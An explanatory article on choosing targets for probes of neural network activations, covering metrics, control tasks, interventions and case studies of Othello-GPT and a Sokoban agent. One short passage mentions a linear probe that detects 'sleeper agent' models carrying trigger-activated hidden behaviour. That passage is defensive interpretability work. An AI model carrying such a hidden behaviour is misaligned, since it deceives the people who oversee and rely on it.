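# Choosing the level of abstraction at which to probe a neural network's internal representations

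## What a probe is and what its level of abstraction means

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property using only a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Researchers train the probe but keep the network's weights frozen. Specialists in language processing first built probes to learn whether language models encode grammar. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), probes have since become one of the most widely used tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, and researchers now also use them to detect hidden behaviour in AI systems.

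Whoever builds a probe must choose its target, the property it predicts. The target may be a broad category such as "dangerous", an intermediate variable such as a planned direction of movement, or the next action. These targets differ in their level of abstraction, and the choice among them can determine whether the probe succeeds and what its success means.

### Activations and the linear probe

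Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one list for each token. That list, a vector h of perhaps several thousand numbers, is the activation at that layer and token position.

The commonest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

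score = w · h + b

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the property is present. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions. A probe for more than two classes computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

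To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations from one layer and position, and adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that were not used in training. In a typical case, described in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, for about 40,000 sentences. The probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and a linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right.

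The split between training and test data can also distort a probe's accuracy. In the comments on the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, readers asked why some probes had scored below 50% on a yes-or-no question. The cause was probably a small data set in which no place name was correlated with truth overall. If most of the training statements about India were true, then most of the test statements about India were false, and a probe that had learned "India means true" would get most of them wrong.

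### Measuring success

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when the target is rare. If 50 of 1,000 cases are positive, a probe that labels every case negative is 95% accurate but useless. Three other measures help avoid this problem.

AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when positives are rare.

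Macro F1 depends on the threshold. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases the probe assigns to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of cases in the class that the probe assigns to it). Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes with equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between predicted and true labels. With TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones, it is

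(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning chance. In the example, the probe that always answers "no" has a macro F1 of 0.49 and, by convention, a Matthews coefficient of 0. Suppose a better probe flags 60 cases and is right about 40 of them. Accuracy rises only from 95% to 97%, while macro F1 rises to 0.86 and the Matthews coefficient to 0.71.

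### What "level" covers

A target's "level" covers at least four separate choices, though people speak of it as if it were one scale. We can illustrate these choices with a network that drives a car towards a pedestrian crossing.

One choice is grain, or how finely the label divides the cases. "Brake hard", "slow down" and "do anything other than continue" are increasingly coarse labels for what the car may do.

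Targets also differ in where they lie on the path from the input to its consequences, and two targets of equal grain can be far apart on it. "A pedestrian is on the crossing" describes the situation. "It is dangerous to continue" is a judgement about the situation, "stop before the line" is a plan, "apply the brake now" is an action, and "nobody was hurt" is an outcome. The outcome depends partly on things outside the network, such as the state of the road, so a probe can at best forecast it.

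The label's frame of reference also matters. A label can give the same pedestrian's position as north of the car or straight ahead of it. Anyone who knows the car's heading can convert one into the other, but if the network computes in one of these frames, a linear probe may be able to read only the label in that frame.

Finally, a probe's target can be near or far ahead, such as the next step or the final outcome. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows why this distinction matters. When a language model reasons in writing, it often mentions candidate answers before it settles on one, so the answer it will mention next and the answer it will finally give are different targets. In an exploratory intervention that often changed the next mention, the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. A researcher who assumed that a probe for the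 next mention was detecting the final decision would have been wrong about what that signal controls.

The level of abstraction is what the label means, and it is separate from the choice of layer, which is where in the network one reads. The evidence only partly supports the idea that early layers hold descriptions of the input and late layers hold abstractions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. They argue that a claim about linear representation has no definite meaning until one specifies the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature and the data. The level of abstraction is part of the definition of the feature. A probe may therefore fail because any of the four was poorly chosen.

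Nor is level the choice of unit, meaning the part of the network that one examines or changes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare such units:

- Whole layers are few and easy to search, but they carry everything at once.
- Single neurons are easy to list too. Many of them respond to several unrelated concepts.
- Attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, have the same drawback, and when a researcher disables one, others sometimes compensate.
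- A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a subspace is a set of several directions. They often match a concept more closely, but there are infinitely many of them, so one has to find them by optimisation, which may turn up something that the network does not itself use.

Mueller and colleagues call this a search for the right "unit of abstraction", a term that is easy to confuse with the target's level of abstraction. A linear probe always yields a direction, whether its target is as broad as "danger" or as narrow as "brake".

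### Why a coarser label can be harder to read

A coarse label is not always easier for a linear probe to predict than a fine one, even when the coarse label can be computed from the fine one. In that case, the activation cannot carry more information about the coarse label than about the fine one, and anyone who knows the fine label can look up the coarse one. For example, four equally likely actions amount to two bits of information, and sorting them into two equal classes leaves one bit.

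Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and four equally frequent actions place it at the corners of a square: A at (1, 1), B at (1, −1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate each corner from the other three. For example, the score x + y − 1 separates A from the others because it equals 1 at A, −1 at B and D, and −3 at C.

A linear probe cannot be perfect when each class consists of two opposite corners, A with C and B with D, perhaps because A and C alter a file and B and D do not. For any linear score, the contributions of x and y cancel when the values at A and C are added, leaving 2b. The values at B and D also add up to 2b. A perfect probe would need positive scores at A and C, which makes b positive, and negative scores at B and D, which makes b negative. Since b cannot be both, the probe gets at least one corner wrong and its accuracy cannot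 exceed 75%. The score x + y − 1 reaches that limit by classifying every corner except C correctly.

Every linear probe for this target has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even one that is 75% accurate. A half-turn of the square swaps A with C and B with D, which leaves both classes unchanged but reverses the ranking of the scores. Reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. Since the classes contain the same points as before, the AUROC must also be unchanged, so a = 1 − a and a = 0.5.

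The activations always contain the information needed to determine the class. A linear probe for the four actions, followed by a table that assigns each action to its class, makes no mistakes, and neither does a non-linear probe that multiplies x by y. If the researcher had grouped neighbouring corners, A with B and C with D, the coarse target would have been the easiest to probe, because x alone would determine the class. How easy a coarse target is to probe depends on how its grouping fits the geometry of the activations.

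The 75% limit may not hold for real activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Grouping opposite corners is the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. If a network stored the product of x and y as a third number, a linear probe could read the grouping. A network might also make the grouping readable by accident. One commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggested that networks compute each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, and that a probe can exploit the difference. Results in that discussion varied, and one participant, using another model, got over 90% on each of the two features but at most 75% on their XOR.

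Features that a linear probe can read are also not always equally prominent. In the small network that *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses, a linear readout recovers both a basic feature and its XOR with a second feature, but the readout's largest weight is 4 for the basic feature and about 13 for the XOR. Standard training penalises large weights, so it tends to favour the basic feature. This matters when the second feature never varies in the training data, because the basic feature and the XOR then either always agree or always disagree. A probe that learned the XOR would give reversed answers once the second feature changed.

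### Control tasks and baselines

A non-linear probe classifies the four corners correctly, but it does the grouping itself. Its success shows that the class can be computed from the activation, which doesn't establish that the network had computed it. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

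Their remedy is the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The comparison below includes multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks with their own hidden layer.

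| Probe for part-of-speech tags | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are indistinguishable by accuracy on the real task, but the large MLP could have reached its score mostly by memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

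One weakness of control tasks is that the score depends on the network as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially, because memorising the tags is easier when the activations already make word identity easy to read. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses control tasks more narrowly, to compare two probes on newer language models. It subtracts the selectivity of a linear probe from that of an MLP, and treats a negative result as a sign that the MLP's extra flexibility has led it to fit spurious patterns.

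Two baselines help in interpreting a probe's accuracy. The first is a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. The activations of this network still depend on the input, and a probe can often read simple properties from them, so only the margin above this baseline reflects what the trained network learned. The second baseline predicts the target directly from the input, such as the text, image or board. If a classifier that sees only the road scene predicts braking as well as the probe does, the probe may be detecting the pedestrian rather than the decision to brake. Distinguishing the two requires matched controls, such as scenes with the same sort of pedestrian in which the car does not brake. These controls matter more the further the target is from the input, because situations and actions usually occur together.

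### Decodable and causally used

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations. It is causally used if changing its represented value changes the network's output in the way the new value implies. A probe tests only whether a property is decodable. The property may be a by-product that no later layer uses, or it may only correlate with something that later layers do use.

A probe can read information accurately where the network doesn't use it, and poorly where the network does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the activation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, probes recover little about the count from the same places, but replacing them flips the answer. *Linear Representations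 of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that a concept's parent category is linearly decodable in all four models that it tests. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carry the category often only weakly affect the words that the model predicts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

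Whether a model causally uses what a probe detects does not matter for every purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a linear detector for "sleeper agents" (models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that reached an AUROC above 0.99. A reliable correlate is enough for an alarm, but it has to stay reliable in new conditions, and the original test score does not guarantee that.

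### Three interventions

To test for causal use, researchers change an activation during a run and observe the output. Three methods are common, and the square illustrates each one. Here, x is the direction of interest.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Adding 2 to x moves D from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), where A is. If the network uses x, it should then tend towards action A. Adding too much produces an activation unlike any the network normally computes, so odd behaviour afterwards proves little. A failure to steer can be just as uninformative. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports that its own steering experiment was uninterpretable because the apparatus failed a check fixed in advance.

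Removal deletes the component of the activation along the direction and leaves the rest, so A and D both become (0, 1). If performance drops, the network probably needed something in that direction. The network may still use the property even if performance doesn't drop, because other components can hold a second copy. A non-linear probe can sometimes recover the property even after repeated removal of every direction that a linear probe finds.

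Interchange replaces the component with its value from a run on a different input. Researchers run the network on an input that leads to A, record its x, and insert that value into a run that would have led to D. Because the network itself produced the value, this avoids the worst problems with steering. They can take the component from a probe or learn it by optimisation. As Mueller and colleagues point out, swapping a whole layer gives the same output as swapping the input, so the swap shows nothing about any particular property.

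### When an activation represents something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) combines these tests into three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The Information criterion requires that the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe establishes. The Use criterion requires that the network use that information for its task. Researchers can test this by making the property harder for every plausible probe to read, without changing other properties, and checking whether the network performs worse. The Misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations can be wrong about the property and that this error can explain a failure by the network.

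In Harding's example of an error, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and altering nothing else, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. The criterion helps in choosing a target because it separates what is true of the world from what the network represents. In the driving example, a probe trained on whether a pedestrian is present and a probe trained on whether the network has detected one would differ in the cases that cause accidents, such as when the network misses a pedestrian.

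Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and accepts that real experiments satisfy them only to a degree. The hardest part is changing the target property while leaving other properties unchanged. Researchers can check only a limited number of other properties, and some are so closely correlated with the target that no available intervention changes one without the other. Harding suggests that in such cases it may be indeterminate which of the two properties the activations represent. This problem is especially likely with neighbouring levels of abstraction. If a car brakes for every pedestrian and for nothing else, "pedestrian ahead" and "about to brake" label the same examples, so probe scores give no reason to prefer either description.

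## Othello: piece colours or "mine and yours"

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of the moves already played. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to study whether a language model that learns only to continue sequences memorises correlations between their items or also represents the process that produced them. In Othello, that process is a changing board. A short program can work out the true board from the moves, so researchers can check exactly how well a probe recovers it.

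### A network that learns from lists of moves

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move passes.

The network is an eight-layer transformer whose activations each have 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contain no board, colours or rules, and neighbouring squares such as B4 and C4 enter the network as unrelated symbols. Because the moves are random, the network learns which moves are legal, not which are good, so it has no strategy to probe for, unlike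 the puzzle-solving networks in which researchers have looked for future moves.

After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained the network again without the games that open with C5, which make up about a quarter of all possible games.

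### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes stayed above 20% in every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they reached on an untrained network. With one hidden layer added (two-layer probes), the error rate fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer, against 26.2% on the untrained network.

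Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. If the two-layer probe had been able to work out the board from the moves by itself, it should have done well on the untrained network too. But this baseline cannot exclude the possibility that the trained network does most of the computation and the probe completes it.

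### The same discs with different labels

Nanda instead labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the core results. The full experiments are in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), where linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy.

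Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same pattern in a network they trained themselves (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*). The table gives the percentage accuracy of their linear probes and of Li and colleagues' two-layer probes.

| Layer | Linear: black, white, empty | Two-layer: black, white, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
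| 2 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the simpler probe beats the more flexible one in every layer.

The first two moves of a game show why. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. The disc on E5 stays black throughout.

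| Square | After black's move (white to play) | After white's reply (black to play) |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| D4 | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |

E5 keeps its colour, but its label switches because the turn has passed to the other player. D4 changes colour and keeps its label.

Suppose the activation stores the owner of E5 as a number x, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the player to move as y, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A black disc on E5 is then at (−1, −1) after black's move and at (1, 1) after white's reply. A white disc would be at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each colour therefore occupies two opposite corners of a square, which is the XOR arrangement that no linear probe can separate.

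A straight boundary could still classify three of the four corners correctly, but ordinary training would not find it. If the corners are equally common, reversing the sign of the probe's weights leaves the training loss unchanged. Because the loss is also convex, weights of zero, halfway between the two, do at least as well, so the probe ends up guessing the colour.

The published scores fit this account. About 53% of the labels are "empty", so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time. The linear colour probes score between 75% and 80%. Recognising empty squares is easy, because a square outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy as soon as the first layer's attention heads had run.

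A two-layer probe can recover the colour by multiplying x by y. The survey's doubt was therefore partly right, because the probe itself converted owner to colour. But the network had already done the hard part, which is keeping track of the flips.

### Is the new target just easier?

Both sets of labels have three classes, so the grain is the same and only the frame of reference has changed. (To convert one set into the other, researchers usually infer whose turn it is from whether the move number is odd or even. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, point out that this fails after a pass, which the list of moves does not mark.)

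*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests whether the new labels are simply easier to predict from the moves. Its baseline uses a record of who placed each disc and when, but doesn't use the network or compute any flips. The baseline predicts black, white and empty with 80% accuracy, and mine, yours and empty with 81%, so the two targets are about equally hard. The linear colour probe scores 74%, below the baseline, so it is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine and yours reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

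Garg's two-layer colour probe reached only 89% accuracy, compared with the 98% that Li and colleagues reported, probably because it had less training data. Choosing the wrong frame increases the data a flexible probe needs, because the probe must learn from examples how to convert "mine and yours" into colours.

A network that labels the pieces "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of the rule for legal moves, because the rule is then the same for both players. The attention heads fit this explanation. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. In the network of Hazineh and colleagues, almost all the heads in the third and fourth layers do this.

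The distinction between mine and yours also has a structure that is shared across squares. A linear probe that classifies each of the 64 squares as empty, mine or yours has 192 separate directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that combines a vector for the square with a vector for its state, and uses the same three state vectors for every square. It reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters as the linear probe. Two dimensions were enough for the state vectors. Roughly, one separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates mine from yours.

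### What a need for a non-linear probe may mean

When a non-linear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, the network may store the property non-linearly, or the probe may be computing the property itself. Othello-GPT illustrates a third possibility, that the network stores a closely related property linearly and the researcher has probed for the wrong one. Black and white seem the obvious labels to someone looking at a board, and Nanda and colleagues describe this kind of mistake as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

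Whether a representation counts as linear depends on the variable one has in mind. For example, the gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them. If a neuron encoded the squared distance, one could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of the quantity used in the formula.

The Othello case also suggests testing for this kind of mistake by holding a suspected second variable fixed. In positions where black is to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear colour probe trained only on those positions should do very well. On white's turns, the same probe should label black discs white and white discs black. This reversal would point to the player to move as the missing variable. A researcher who switched to a more flexible probe instead would get a good score without learning whether the network represents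 discs by colour or as "mine and yours".

A frame can also differ in how it divides up the board. Othello-GPT represents its board cell by cell, but *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on Sudoku represents the grid by the rows, columns and boxes to which the rules apply.

### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, Li and colleagues changed the represented state of one square and checked whether the predicted moves became those legal on the edited board. They adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the two-layer probe's output matched the new state. They did this at every layer from the fourth to the eighth. If they had edited only one layer, later layers could still have used unedited information.

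They scored each of 1,000 cases by counting errors. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors without an intervention and 0.12 with one. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, for which the network cannot have memorised the right moves. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

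Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with steering. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction. The table shows the average number of errors.

| Edit | No intervention | Two-layer probe | Linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
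| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both methods worked, although one used colour labels and the other used ownership labels. In any single position, turning a white disc black is the same edit as turning "yours" into "mine" (or the reverse), so success in one position doesn't show which frame the network uses. The better evidence is that one fixed direction per ownership label works whichever player is to move, whereas a colour direction would have to reverse after every move.

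The layer also matters. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted move, although the probes were almost perfect there, probably because the network had finished using the board by that point. They also trained a network with only one layer, which chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from this network, but the network did not causally use that information, since editing the board did not change its moves in the expected way.

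Nanda and colleagues found another linear feature, which marks the discs that the latest move flipped. After white's reply in the example, D4 has this feature and E5 does not. Probes for it reached an F1 score of 97%. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the network's predictions moved towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect is weaker than editing the owner directly, but it shows that the network uses the feature. Someone who thought of the board only as a list of square contents might not have probed for it.

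### Does the network compute a whole board?

Some evidence suggests that the network can sometimes predict legal moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the probes could read the full board. Few empty squares are left by then, and most of them may be legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts.

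In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) wanted evidence that did not rest on probes, which can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello games. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of the predicted moves were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%.

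They then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. After mapping, the cosine similarity between models ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider considerably stronger evidence of an internal board than the earlier probes gave. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. They compared models trained on only 20,000 games, and about a quarter to a third of those models' predictions on random games were illegal. Models can also have similar activations because they process the same list of moves in similar ways. A similarity score cannot show whether the models share a representation of colour, ownership or something else. The study does show that more than one architecture can learn legal Othello moves.

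*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines how individual neurons use the board. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain square is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a local pattern that makes one specific move legal, such as a diagonal line of discs.

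To test whether the network uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal. They did this in positions containing that pattern and in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second. The neurons therefore have an effect specific to their pattern, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

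Local rules also seem to help build the board. Singh and colleagues cite a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The rule does not depend on who owned those discs, so alone it would sometimes be wrong. Many such rules may combine to produce the accurate board that probes read. In that case, "the state of the board" would be a good description of what the middle layers contain but a poor one of how the network computes it.

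The network appears to have only one linear representation of the board. Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations after layer 5 and trained new linear probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the level expected from random guessing among three labels.

A broader target, whether a move is legal, was harder to read than the board. Cao and colleagues fed the network both legal and illegal moves and trained linear probes on the activation at each move to tell the two apart. The probes were 89% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94, while probes for individual squares reached 99.4% in the same layer. A probe that also had to name the broken rule was 78% accurate. Accuracy may be lower because every game in the training data is legal, so training never required the network to check moves already made. Cao and colleagues did not test whether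 the network uses this information.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained one on about 140,000 games between expert players, and even two-layer colour probes on that network had an error of at least 9.4%. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others showing that this network can rate a move as legal after one sequence and illegal after another that leads to the same board.

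## Sokoban and a maze: squares, directions and future moves

Othello-GPT learned from random games, so probes could only show how it represents the current board. A network trained to reach a goal may also represent what it is going to do, and researchers can describe this future behaviour at several levels of abstraction. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these levels in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

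### The game and the agent

Sokoban is played on an eight-by-eight grid of squares, some of them walls. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and has to get four boxes onto four target squares. It pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box that ends up in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent runs out of moves.

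The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it keeps a memory from one step to the next. It has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. The memory has the same layout as the board. In each layer, every square has its own 32 numbers, which the network updates mostly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square.

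Bush and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. It tried moves and received a reward for each box it got onto a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. This is called "model-free" training because nobody gives the network a simulator of the game. After 250 million steps, the network solved 97.3% of unseen levels. It solved more of the difficult levels when researchers made it stand still for the first few steps, which gave it extra computation before acting. We would expect this of a network that plans, but the result doesn't show what the plan consists of.

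### Three ways to label the future

Suppose four squares, O, P, Q and R, lie in a row from left to right. A box stands on P, the last empty target is R, and the agent is on the square above O. The agent steps down onto O. It then steps right onto P, pushing the box to Q, and right again onto Q, pushing the box onto R and finishing the level.

| Square | Will the agent step on it again? | Direction of the agent's next arrival | Direction of the next push off it |
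|---|---|---|---|
| O | yes | down | never |
| P | yes | right | right |
| Q | yes | right | right |
| R | no | never | never |

The coarse target records only whether the agent will step on a square again or, for boxes, whether it will push a box off that square again. The intermediate target adds the direction and keeps "never" as a fifth class. The most literal target ignores the squares and lists the actions by time. In this example, they are down in one step, right in two and right in three. If the agent paused for one step before setting off, every timed label would shift, but the table would stay the same.

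All these labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the level ends. A probe succeeds if the activations carry information about the agent's own future moves, whether those moves are good or bad.

### What the probes could read

A directional probe takes the 32 numbers at one square and computes a score for each of five classes, so it has 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained one probe per layer and applied it to every square. They also trained larger probes on patches of three by three squares, and baseline probes that were given the contents of the same squares on the board instead of the network's activations. The macro F1 scores below are averages of their published F1 scores over the five classes.

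| Target and input | Board only | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's direction, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box's direction, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box's direction, 3×3 patch | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The patch doubles the baseline's score but raises the scores of the probes on the network much less, so most of what the network represents about a square's future seems to be located at that square. A linear baseline is a weak comparison, but working out where the boxes will go is the hard part of Sokoban, and a probe with 160 weights is unlikely to be doing that itself.

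The coarse labels scored only mildly higher than the directions, which Bush and colleagues take as a sign that the agent has learned the directions and not just the simpler yes-or-no version. The size of the gap is poor evidence for this because the two tasks have different numbers of classes. A directional probe loses points for confusing "left" with "up", a mistake the coarse probe can't make. A rough correction using the published precision and recall for "never" shows the effect. Counting all four directions as "yes" raises the macro F1 of the layer 3 directional probe for the agent from 0.85 to about 0.96, with no new training. A higher score on the coarse label therefore doesn't mean that the label fits the network better.

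A better argument for the same conclusion starts with a hypothetical network that perfectly represents which squares the agent will visit but nothing about direction. If the four directions were equally common, a probe on this network could predict direction only at chance, so its F1 would be 1 for "never" and 0.25 for each direction, an average of 0.40. The actual probes scored at least 0.80, so the agent must represent directions. It could still have a separate representation of the coarse property.

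Bush and colleagues also replaced the direction in which the agent arrives at a square with the direction in which it leaves, and the direction in which a box leaves with the direction in which it arrives. With probes that read a single square, scores fell moderately for the agent and slightly for boxes. The level of detail stayed the same but the frame of reference changed, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello. The original pair of directions probably fits the game better, because the agent pushes a box off a square by moving onto that square in the same direction.

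### Plans by place or by time

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. A timed action doesn't belong to any one square, so they gave each probe all 2,048 numbers in a layer. With five possible actions, each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a directional probe. These probes beat a baseline given only the board, but not by much.

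Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent does not plan by listing the action it will take at each future step. On their account, the plan assigns directions to squares on the board rather than to time steps. The timed probes' small advantage would then come from what can be inferred from those directions.

Arrows would be hard for a linear probe to convert into a timed list of actions. Finding the agent's third action, for example, would require locating the agent, finding the neighbouring square whose arrow the agent is about to follow, going there, and repeating this twice more. Each step combines two facts, such as "the agent is here" and "the arrow next to it points right", but a linear probe can only add up the contributions of separate facts. Where several planned paths meet, the arrows may not even determine which path the agent will take first.

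The place-indexed account therefore predicts the poor scores, but so do other accounts. The network might store a timed list in a form that a linear probe can't read, and Bush and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes may be too restrictive. The next action is the clearest case, since the network is about to choose it and must have the information to do so, whatever a linear probe scores.

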